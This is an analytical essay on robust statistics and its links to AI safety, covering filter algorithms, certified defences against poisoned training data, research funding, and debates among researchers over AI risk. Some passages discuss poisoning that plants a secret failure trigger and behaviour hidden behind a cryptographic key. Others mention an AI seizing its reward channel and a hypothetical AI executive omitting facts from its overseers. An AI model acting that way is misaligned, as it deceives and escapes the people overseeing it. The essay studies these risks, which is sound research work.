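In robust statistics, the adversary changes some of the data before the algorithm runs. The statistician must then estimate something simple, usually an average, without knowing which data are genuine. John Tukey and Peter Huber founded the field in the early 1960s. From 2016, computer scientists revived it by finding fast methods that still work when each item in the data has hundreds or thousands of measurements. A few of these researchers had also said they were interested in the risks of advanced AI, and funders worried about those risks paid for some of the work.

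### The contamination model

If someone replaces one of 1,000 blood pressure readings with a billion, the average becomes about a million. They can move the average as far as they like by changing that one reading, but the median will barely move.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe the usual modern version of the problem, the strong contamination model:

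1. Nature draws n points independently from an unknown distribution that belongs to a known family, such as bell curves.
2. The adversary looks at all the points, removes up to a fraction ε of them and puts anything it likes in their place.
3. The algorithm receives the altered data and estimates the mean of the original distribution.

Huber's older model is milder. The data come from a mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

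where X is the clean distribution and N is noise of the adversary's choice. This adversary can't see the clean points or delete any.

In both models, some error remains however much data the statistician collects. If two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by about ε, the adversary can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No algorithm can then tell which curve is the true one, so an error of order ε is unavoidable. In one dimension, the median keeps the error to that order. For example, if 10% of the data in Huber's model are noise, all of it far to the right, the median moves by only 0.14 standard deviations.

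### Why thousands of dimensions were a problem

Now suppose that each item has 10,000 measurements, as genetic data might. The statistician can take the median of each measurement separately, and each median may be off by 0.14. Together, these errors can put the estimate a straight-line distance of 0.14 × √10,000, or 14, from the true value. In d dimensions, the error grows like ε√d.

Removing outliers before averaging doesn't solve this. A clean point is slightly off in every dimension, so its distance from the mean is typically about √d, which is 100 here. The adversary can put 10% of the points at that distance, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far away, but together they move the average by about 10.

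Tukey had proposed a better kind of median, a point that is close to the middle of the data from every direction. Its error is of order ε whatever the dimension, but it is NP-hard to compute in general, and approximations to it get worse as the dimension grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Huber's complaint in 1997 that the recently proposed methods couldn't handle even a medium-sized problem, a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

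### The filter

In 2016, two groups independently published similar methods that made robust estimation computationally tractable in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues presented theirs in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, and Lai, Rao and Vempala in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*.

The central idea is that outliers can move the average a long way only if many of them pull in the same direction, and this increases the variance in that direction. In the example above, the variance rises from 1 to about 900. More generally, if a fraction ε of the points moves the average by δ, those points must lie about δ/ε from the true mean in that direction. They then add roughly

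ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. The filter algorithm uses this to find them:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most, which is a standard calculation on the covariance matrix.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would give, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the points that lie further out in that direction than clean data should, and go back to step 1.

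The filter throws away some good points too, but it can be designed to remove more bad points than good. It also leaves some bad points in. Outliers scattered in random directions may be impossible to recognize, but they do little harm because their effects mostly cancel.

A careful adversary can still hide a small shift. It can delete clean points from the tails of the bell curve, which lowers the variance by an amount of order ε ln(1/ε), and then add outliers that raise it again by the same amount. Setting δ²/ε equal to ε ln(1/ε) gives an error of

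δ ≈ ε√ln(1/ε)

The formula no longer includes the dimension. The figures below leave out constant factors and apply to normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in every direction.

| Method | Error | With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions | Fast enough to use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Unlimited | Unlimited | Yes |
| Average without distant points | ε√d | 10 | Yes |
| Median of each measurement | ε√d | 10 | Yes |
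| Tukey's median | ε | 0.1 | No |
| Filter | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.15 | Yes |

Lai, Rao and Vempala's bound had an extra factor that grows like √log d, which is about 3 in this example.

The filter needed more work before anyone could use it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found that a naive version removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they added ways to tune the cut-off to the data. They also reduced the data the theory required to about d/ε² points, or a million in the example. They then tested the filter on a well-known European genetic dataset, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A few corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter recovered it. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) later gave a version whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data.

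This progress came partly from giving up some worst-case analysis. Tukey's median is hard to compute for arbitrary data, but the filter only has to work when most of the data are random draws from a well-behaved distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Diakonikolas and Kane's survey began as a chapter for a book called *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*.

### When most of the data are bad

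In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what can be learned when only a fraction α of the data are genuine and α may be far below one half. The data are then not enough to determine a single correct answer. For example, if half the data are real and the other half are an exact copy shifted to one side, there is no way to tell which half is real.

Even when most of the data are fake, an algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning. Fake data that resemble the real data do little damage, and the algorithm can separate fake data that differ a lot into their own cluster. If a fraction α of the data is real, and the real data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 90%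 of the data fake, that is about 3.2σ, regardless of the dimension.

Someone then has to pick an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small set of data that people have carefully checked, an approach they call the semi-verified model. The number of checked points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers on the list, so a handful may be enough.

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, looked for the property of clean data that makes robust estimation possible. When the goal is to estimate an average, a data set is resilient if deleting any small fraction of it hardly changes that average. People's heights are resilient in this sense, but their wealth often isn't. In a group of 100 people that includes one billionaire, deleting the billionaire lowers the average by about $10 million.

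Resilience is enough to estimate the average of the clean data, even if the statistician doesn't know which points are fake. Suppose the clean data were resilient, and the statistician finds any large resilient subset of the corrupted data. That subset must share most of its points with the clean data. The average of the shared points is close to the average of each set, so the two averages are close to each other. Finding such a subset quickly is a separate problem, which methods like the filter address.

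### Certified defences against poisoned data

Anyone who can open an account on a website may be able to add to the data a company uses to train a model. Adding false examples to damage the model is called data poisoning. Researchers had usually tested defences against the attacks they knew about, so they did not know whether a cleverer attack would succeed.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from every attack of a given size. Their attacker knows the defence and all the clean data, and may add εn false examples to n real ones. The defender discards examples that lie too far from the average of their class, then trains a classifier on the rest. For any classifier θ, let

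U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss on any example that the defence lets through)

The smallest value of U over all classifiers is a limit on the average loss that any attacker can cause. To find it, the algorithm repeatedly picks the most damaging example for the current classifier and updates the classifier to handle it. The examples it picks form an attack. Steinhardt and colleagues treat this as a problem in online learning, so the gap between the limit and the damage from that attack is at most the average regret. With a low-regret algorithm, the attack causes nearly as much loss as the limit allows, so the defender knows the limit isn't loose.

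They tested this on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB film reviews, which a program sorts into positive and negative. The results differed greatly depending on whether the defender knew the true class averages.

| Data | Class averages the defender uses | False examples added | Highest test error under the attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | True | 30% | At most 4% |
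| Dogs and fish | True | 30% | At most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 23%, up from 12% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Calculated from the poisoned data | 30% | 40%, up from 1% |
| Dogs and fish | Calculated from the poisoned data | 30% | 22%, up from 1% |

In the first two rows, the certified limits on error were 7% and 10%. IMDB was much easier to attack because its reviews contain about 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. That gives an attacker many ways to write damaging reviews that pass the outlier test. About 750 false reviews nearly doubled the error.

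The last two rows are more realistic, since a real defender doesn't know the true averages. The attacker can put many false examples in one place, which drags the calculated average towards them and makes them look normal. But the digits and the animals were still safe with at most 5% false examples.

The limits depend on two approximations: that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that removing outliers doesn't discard important clean examples. The limits also require a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers presented attacks that defeat defenses of this kind.

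The certificate limits the average loss on ordinary test cases, even under the worst false data. An attacker could therefore make a model fail only on one secret phrase without exceeding that limit.

### Who had advanced AI in mind?

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on all three of these projects as a doctoral student at Stanford, is the clearest link between robust statistics and concern about advanced AI. On his student web page, he listed "provably secure machine learning" as one of his aims, meaning systems that are secure against every attack within a well-defined threat model. He also mentioned his interest in the long-term impacts of AI and listed a 2015 essay on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. In a later statement for the Future of Life Institute's page *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*,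 he wrote that AI might automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades.

His technical papers emphasize the connection much less. *Learning from Untrusted Data* gives three motives: theoretical interest, the choice between a little good data and a lot of poor data, and a new way to study mixtures of distributions. It also mentions secure learning systems, but not advanced AI. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (Steinhardt, 2018), covers only outliers, resilience and algorithms.

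The funders were more explicit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended $255,160 for a project by Percy Liang, Steinhardt's supervisor. According to *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), the project started from the idea that safe deployment requires realistic, testable assumptions. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* acknowledges a grant from the institute and funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that treats advanced AI as a possible global catastrophic risk.

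Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a much larger grant of $1,337,600, awarded in May 2017. Robustness against attacks was one of four possible topics. Liang thought researchers could make measurable progress on existing systems and that the resulting principles were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks, though any effect on those risks would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems were most important, but preferred to leave his agenda open. It also wanted to train younger researchers and establish AI safety as a field, which the grant could do even if none of the theorems applied to advanced AI.

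Other grants funded broader work on adversarial robustness, most of it about inputs that fool a finished model rather than about corrupted training data. Open Philanthropy supported three researchers' work "as a means to improve AI safety". It gave MIT $1,430,000 for research by Aleksander Madry, who had popularized adversarial training, and it funded Dawn Song ($330,000) and David Wagner at Berkeley. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a fourth grant with this purpose, $330,000 for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Kolter was also one of the two researchers who showed that worst-case bounds may be unable to explain deep learning.

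A $100,000 gift to Stanford supported Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy explained that security research "probes worst-case performance of learned models" and is a promising way to check that models do the right thing in general. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a December 2019 grant of $1,111,000 to Steinhardt's new group at Berkeley for robustness, value learning and related topics. These grants and the Future of Life Institute's total about $5.2 million if each is counted in full.

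Most of the field was not motivated by concern about AI risk, as far as its publications show. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* lists funding from science agencies, universities and companies, but none from organizations concerned with AI risk. Its authors wanted methods that still work when a statistical model is only approximately true. One of them, Li (2018), wrote in the thesis *Principled Approaches to Robust Machine Learning and Beyond* that the problem matters because machine learning is increasingly used for important tasks. Researchers may have had other motives that they didn't publish, but they didn't need to worry about advanced AI to find the problem interesting.

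### Does the mathematics apply to a misaligned optimizer?

The theorems assume a limit on the share of bad data. A corrupted 5% of the data can't move a robust average far, because the other 95% outweighs it. A misaligned optimizer, however, chooses all of its own actions, and a single one might be enough to cause a catastrophe that no majority of good actions could cancel.

They also need assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error for an ε of 0.1 rises from about 0.1 to about 0.3. Without any assumptions, robust estimation is impossible. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a known pattern of good behaviour against which bad behaviour stands out, and nobody has such a pattern for situations the system has never faced.

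Robust statistics also treats extreme points as probable errors, but in safety they may be the most important data. The warehouse robot from the section on safe reinforcement learning caused no damage on 9,999 days and a $250,000 fire on one. A robust estimate of its average daily damage would be close to zero, because the method would discard the fire as an outlier.

Finally, an agent trained on clean data can still learn the wrong goal. Nobody had poisoned the training levels of the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

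The mathematics fits much better when the danger is tampering with a system's training data. Suppose a company trains a model on ratings from 1,000 people and believes that at most 50 are dishonest. That is very close to the contamination model, whether the dishonest raters are vandals, competitors or software agents. If another AI model supplies most of the ratings, the honest share may fall below half, and the company would need something like the semi-verified model. That requires some of the ratings to be honest and people to have checked a few correctly. Checking could be difficult if the ratings concern work that people can't judge well.

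Safety researchers continued to treat robustness as part of their subject, but not all of it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Steinhardt wrote with Hendrycks, Carlini and others, lists robustness as one of four problems and puts alignment under a separate heading. By February 2023, when he gave the talk *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023), Steinhardt was concentrating on how to make a system follow its designers' intended goals, a problem that remains even when every training example is genuine.

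## Which leaders called for robust AI while discounting existential risk, and on what grounds?

In February 2016 Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave his presidential address on how to make AI systems robust. A year earlier he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, a former AAAI president, had written that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Both seem to have known the mathematics of the worst case, but they did not entirely reject the existential framing, since later in 2015 they also called for research on how people might lose control of AI.

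### Dietterich's eight ideas

Dietterich's published address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is about systems whose errors could kill people or do enormous damage, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots, power grids and autonomous weapons. He lists five things these systems must withstand: mistakes by their operators, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and anything their models leave out. Much of the writing on AI safety is about badly specified goals. Dietterich mentions them, giving the example of telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as soon as possible, but he concentrates on the last two.

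He calls the uncertainty that a model represents "known unknowns", and whatever the model leaves out "unknown unknowns". He has four ideas for each.

| Idea | For which unknowns | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization | Known | Plans against an adversary with a limited budget |
| Regularization | Known | Keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Known | Improve the worst outcomes, for example through CVaR |
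| Robust inference | Known | Reaches conclusions that hold for a range of probabilities |
| Detecting model failures | Unknown | Notices unfamiliar inputs before acting on them |
| Causal models | Unknown | Capture relationships that survive a change of conditions |
| Portfolios of methods | Unknown | Provide an alternative when one method fails |
| Larger models | Unknown | Leave less of the world out |

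The first three ideas are based on the theorems about budgets, support vector machines and CVaR from earlier sections. Dietterich also explains why an average can be a bad objective in conservation: a policy might have a good expected reward even though the protected species goes extinct a quarter of the time.

The ideas for handling unknown unknowns come with far fewer guarantees. No model can be complete. For example, nobody can list every condition for a car to start, such as having no potato in the tailpipe. A bigger model also needs more training data. Dietterich therefore looks to biology, where organisms survive with inaccurate models of the world partly because populations are diverse. His best example of diversity in software is SATzilla, which picks among several programs for solving logic problems. It solved 92% of 1,490 problems within 20 minutes each, while the best of three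 single programs solved 80%.

### Insects outside the list

Dietterich's research shows how hard it is to detect unknown unknowns. To monitor the health of rivers, his team trained a program to identify 54 groups of stream insects from photographs. But the nets that collect the insects also pick up leaves, twigs and other species. The program had to assign every image to one of its 54 groups, so it was certain to get all of these wrong.

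The team then let the classifier reject images when its confidence was low. With the threshold set so that the two kinds of error were equally common, it rejected more than 20% of the insects it had been trained to recognize and accepted more than 20% of the objects that were new to it. A separate anomaly detector worked better in a test with letters, but not well enough. It was trained only on A and B, and had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the other letters.

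The Future of Life Institute, which also supported Percy Liang's work, recommended $200,000 for Thomas Dietterich's research. According to the project summary in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), the systems would first ensure that their actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximize utility. In 2018 the team presented a method that, with high probability, detects 99% of unfamiliar objects. This guarantee requires a representative sample of what the system will encounter and an estimate that doesn't understate the share of unfamiliar objects. It no longer holds if the mix of objects changes after the sample is taken.

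Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reported limited progress since the address. Two standard outlier detectors, applied to the features inside a neural network, were no better than guessing at identifying new kinds of image. A simpler measure, the strength of the network's response to its top-scoring category, did better. When one image of a new kind was paired with one of a familiar kind, this measure ranked the new one as more unusual between 73% and 91% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

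He attributed this to networks detecting only the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained to recognize elephants would therefore not detect the wings on a winged elephant. He called foundation models, which learn from very broad data, a revolutionary improvement because they can represent nearly everything people know about, although the knowledge they contain may be unreliable.

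Dietterich also warned about near misses that a system doesn't detect. If a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and does so only because one of them jumps out of the way, it would record no problem. He concluded that machine learning needs more than statistical guarantees, which is close to what safety researchers say. But his detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, so they wouldn't catch a system that pursues the wrong goal in familiar surroundings.

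### "Very small and far in the future"

The "science fiction" line comes from *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that January after several famous people had warned about AI. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, criticized the line under a title that now reads *(misleading title removed)*. A commenter, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, objected that the excerpt gave the wrong impression, since the next sentence said that a great deal of work remained on the risks of AI. That seems right, but so does the post author's reply that the quotation was fair and that Dietterich and Horvitz had played down superintelligence in particular.

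That March, Dietterich repeated the view in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), saying the biggest risk is that complex algorithms "may not always work". He also welcomed Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute.

By October the tone had changed. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, left out the line about science fiction. They asked computer scientists to investigate the loss of control of machine intelligence by any route, even if they judge the risk "very small and far in the future". They added that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets wouldn't have to be especially intelligent to be dangerous. (Even their example of a badly instructed car had calmed down, from 300 miles an hour in January to 125.)

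They treated most stories about runaway superintelligence as versions of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which people give a powerful servant careless instructions. Their remedy is a system that works out what people intend and asks when it is unsure. That would help with misunderstandings, but it assumes the system's goal is to do what people want. AIXI could seize the reward channel even if it correctly inferred that its programmers didn't want it to.

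In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dietterich said that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was only doing what it had been programmed to do and hadn't gone rogue. Arbital describes AIXI in much the same way. So the two sides largely agreed on how a system might go wrong, and disagreed more about how likely that was, how soon it might happen and how hard it would be to fix.

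Horvitz later put more emphasis on the extreme cases. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists catastrophic outcomes, including "irrevocable losses of human control", as one of ten priorities for AI. The 2015 article had mentioned "even temporary losses of control". The 2024 paper also calls for laws that keep powerful systems off the market if their makers haven't shown due diligence. It gives no probability, so we can't tell from it how far Horvitz's estimate moved.

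The computer scientists Dubhashi and Lappin were more dismissive. In *AI Dangers* (2017), they wrote that the case for existential risk seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility", and they called the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future exceedingly small. Yet they praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for grounding its concerns in real research. They were right that showing something is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But their low estimate relied mostly on the limits of AI at the time, such as its need for labelled data and restriction to narrow tasks, and this part of their argument is now out of date.

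Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing deep learning, used "robust AI" to mean more reliable intelligence. In 2020 he proposed four steps toward it: combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, give systems much more knowledge, improve their ability to reason, and have them build models of the situations they are in. His plan doesn't involve an adversary. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and argued that AI was dangerous whether or not superintelligence was close.

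### Does computational complexity prevent an intelligence explosion?

Dietterich and Horvitz's most mathematical reason for doubt concerned the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. They wrote that this runs counter to what we know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They made this argument in one sentence and conceded that nobody had explored the question formally.

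The argument may be that many problems in learning and planning are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. In satisfiability, for example, the task is to find values for n yes-or-no variables that meet a list of conditions, and trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. If designing a better AI required such a search, doubling a computer's speed would let it handle only one more variable in the same time, and a thousandfold speedup would add only about ten. A system that kept doubling its own speed would therefore soon gain very little.

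But complexity limits human engineers too, and they have still improved AI. Nothing in the theory puts the limit near human ability. A system also doesn't have to find the best possible design, only one better than the last.

The argument also treats the worst case as if it were typical. Even when a problem is NP-hard, most of the instances people care about may be easy. According to Dietterich's own address, for example, the satisfiability problems that programs could solve in a fixed time grew from about 1,000 constraints in 1998 to about a million in 2010, thanks to many improvements in the algorithms. If every instance had required trying all the combinations, a thousandfold speed-up would have let programs handle only ten more variables. Many practical problems, such as checking a chip design, have structure that a program can exploit.

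A problem's worst-case hardness doesn't show that its typical instances are easy. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys, which is a stronger requirement than having a few hard instances. To say anything about typical instances, someone has to specify which instances occur and how often, as with average loss.

Even standard assumptions about the worst case may be wrong. According to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each said in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, under this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Disproving it wouldn't make these problems easy, because a method that took 2 to the power √n steps would be enough to refute it, and with 10,000 variables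 that is still 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Still, the announcements make the hypothesis an unreliable basis for predicting what AI can't do.

Complexity is a reason to doubt that AI could improve without limit, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could become much more capable than people. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves accepted that self-improvement might lead to "significant jumps in competencies".

### Does hardness make alignment impossible?

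In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws a very different conclusion from worst-case hardness, that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. The central proof shows how to turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe if and only if the formula is true for every input. A method that could quickly verify every policy could therefore also quickly check whether any such formula is always true. This checking problem is coNP-complete, and no fast method for it is known.

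A developer only has to verify one policy, though, and may be able to choose one that is easy to check. Engineers do something similar when they write autopilot software to be easier to validate. Yao lists this as an option, in which developers would limit a system's capability to keep verification feasible.

Yao extends the theorem to systems that may fail occasionally, but only if the tolerated failure rate is below the smallest nonzero rate a system could have. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, a policy that fails on a single combination fails about once in a billion times, and the smallest possible rate falls further as inputs are added. The theorem therefore does not cover a standard of one failure in a billion for larger systems, although Yao concludes that it does for any sufficiently complex one. By the rule of three, about three billion random tests without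 a failure would support that standard, regardless of the number of inputs. These tests would be expensive, and they would not show how a system performs against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being safe. Yao supports this with an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser safety standard, but random sampling would almost certainly find no members of a set of measure zero. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments also applies, because the share of random policies that are safe is weak evidence about the policies that training finds.

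Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare, and replies that a capable system with the wrong objective looks for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a reasonable point about inputs, but the adversary in the hardness proof chooses the policy. The reply would apply to the proof only if someone deliberately built a system to be hard to check. One of Yao's constructions is built this way, with a harmful behaviour hidden behind a cryptographic key. An AI system that writes its successor's code might be able to hide behaviour in the same way, which is a serious concern but much narrower than a proof that alignment is impossible.

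### A reasonable worst case for driving

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who defended training on the maximum loss, also helped develop a worst-case safety model for self-driving cars at Mobileye, a driving technology company. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin with the problem of testing. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and think society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that level of safety would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

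They also reject simulation as a substitute. A simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving policy, but a new policy might confuse human drivers by doing something odd that the simulator doesn't model.

But a guarantee against every possible accident is out of reach as well. A car on a busy motorway has other cars on all sides and can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Only a car that stays in the car park could avoid this. The model therefore borrows the duty of care from law, and asks a car to allow for the reasonable mistakes of other drivers. For a car that follows another in a single lane, the minimum safe distance is

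d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a while it responds and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 77 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would be about 133 metres, and roads with gaps that long would carry far less traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and the values of a, b and B, because these determine what a driver may assume about other drivers.

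They prove that a car will never hit the car in front if it keeps this distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, provided that the other driver stays within the assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed this result with a computer theorem prover. The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception, for which the Mobileye team relies on independent sensor systems and about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

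The four questions about a worst-case claim have unusually good answers for this model, because people can list the ways a car ahead might move, and physics limits all of them.

### Is learning from data safe by definition?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua then applied a similar approach to AI alignment in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), where they ask why practitioners aren't scared. One reason, they say, is that nobody can predict when or whether very advanced AI will arrive. Another is that the usual definition of misalignment covers every harmful side effect, so it would count all technology as unsafe. For example, self-driving cars that work exactly as designed might put drivers out of work and cause social unrest.

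They still take the problem seriously. In one of their scenarios, self-driving cars are trained with a reward for avoiding accidents, staying near the speed limit and driving without jerks. The cars all stop, wait for their confused passengers to get out, lock the doors and drive smoothly along the motorway with nobody inside.

Their solution separates "strategic" misalignment, in which a learner changes the world to get more reward, from accidental side effects and malicious use. The definition uses a verifier, which classifies sequences of world states as acceptable or unacceptable. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in a simulated environment and its final policy leads, with probability at least 1 − δ, to acceptable sequences in that environment.

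They then prove that any program that learns from a fixed data set is non-strategic. In the proof, a state is a pair (x, y), such as a photograph and its correct label, and an action is the program's answer. The verifier receives only the states, and the program's answers don't change which photographs come next, so the answers can't affect the verifier's output.

The theorem is therefore true by construction. For example, a program could learn to answer medical questions from a fixed collection of questions and correct answers. One version gives good advice and another recommends fatal doses. The verifier receives the questions and the correct answers but never the program's answers, so it approves both versions. If someone followed the bad advice and died, the death would have to count, in the paper's terms, as a side effect or as malicious use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that showing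 the verifier only states loses no generality, but this proof fails without that restriction.

For an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator, they rely on a human who can recognize unacceptable sequences. If the human watches ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences and approves them all, the policy is δ-aligned with probability at least 1 − ν. With ν at 5% and δ at 0.1%, the human must watch about 3,000 sequences, which matches the rule of three. They admit that the human might miss something, such as a chatbot that keeps people happy by slowly making them less intelligent.

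The result also holds only inside the simulator. Their own objection from 2017 applies here because a policy might do something in the real world that the simulator doesn't model. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin would have passed this check on its original levels.

Their warnings have held up better than the theorem. They wrote that training by trial and error in the real world is categorically "not safe", and that the danger comes from combining methods that already existed. A company might train a chatbot on huge amounts of text, release it to hundreds of millions of people, and keep improving it with reinforcement learning. Developers now routinely add reinforcement learning after training language models on text, so the theorem about fixed data sets wouldn't cover those models even if its definition were sound.

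## Did researchers fluent in worst-case mathematics resist worst-case arguments about AI, and why?

Dietterich, Horvitz and Shalev-Shwartz all knew worst-case mathematics and doubted the most alarming arguments about AI. But the published doubts of a few people don't show what most of their colleagues thought. Interviews and surveys are better evidence, and they only weakly support the idea that researchers who knew this mathematics resisted these arguments more than other researchers did.

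### What 97 researchers said in 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, at a time when nobody knows how to express such wishes precisely. The instrumental argument is that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it. For instance,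 if people must approve the AI chief executive's plans from a one-page memo, it might leave out whatever would make them object.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. At least 18 of those 55 also called it invalid at some point, so many of them were thinking it through as they spoke. A similar share, 55 of 91, called the instrumental argument valid at some point. The table groups people by the research interests listed on their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person can appear in several rows.

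| Field | People (about) | Called the alignment argument valid | Called the instrumental argument valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Optimization | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Robustness, privacy, security and related | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
| Everyone | 97 | 58% | 60% |

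Researchers in robustness, privacy and security were among the easiest to convince, though they should have been among the hardest if knowing worst-case mathematics made people resistant. But they were grouped with people who work on fairness, on explaining models' decisions and on AI safety itself, some of whom had presumably accepted the arguments beforehand. The label "mathematics or theory" is no better as a measure of who knows worst-case mathematics, because it covers theorists who study averages as well as those who study adversaries.

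The groups are also small. Seven of 16 theorists called the alignment argument valid, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 67%, and this includes the overall figure of 58%. If theorists and the robustness group agreed, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the analysis covered a dozen fields, which make 66 possible pairs, so one or two gaps of this size would not be surprising.

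The result for theorists also depends on how people are assigned to fields. When the analysis classified people by their own descriptions of their work instead of their profiles, the share of theorists who called the alignment argument valid rose to 56% (nine of 16). The share among deep learning researchers fell from 65% to 45%.

There are further reasons for caution. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of people replied to the invitation. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so it probably attracted sociable people more than worried ones. One person tagged most of the answers, without blinding, and nobody checked all the tags. Neither argument is quite a worst-case argument, since a researcher could agree that misdirected systems are dangerous without agreeing that designers should prepare for the worst, or that humanity might die out.

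The answers about timing are more suggestive. Gates asked when AI might have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs. About a fifth of those who answered expected this within 50 years, but none of the 13 in optimization did. By chance, a group of that size would include nobody with that view about one time in twenty. Eight of the 13 still accepted the alignment argument, so most of them seem to have thought the problem was real but distant.

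### What the larger surveys add

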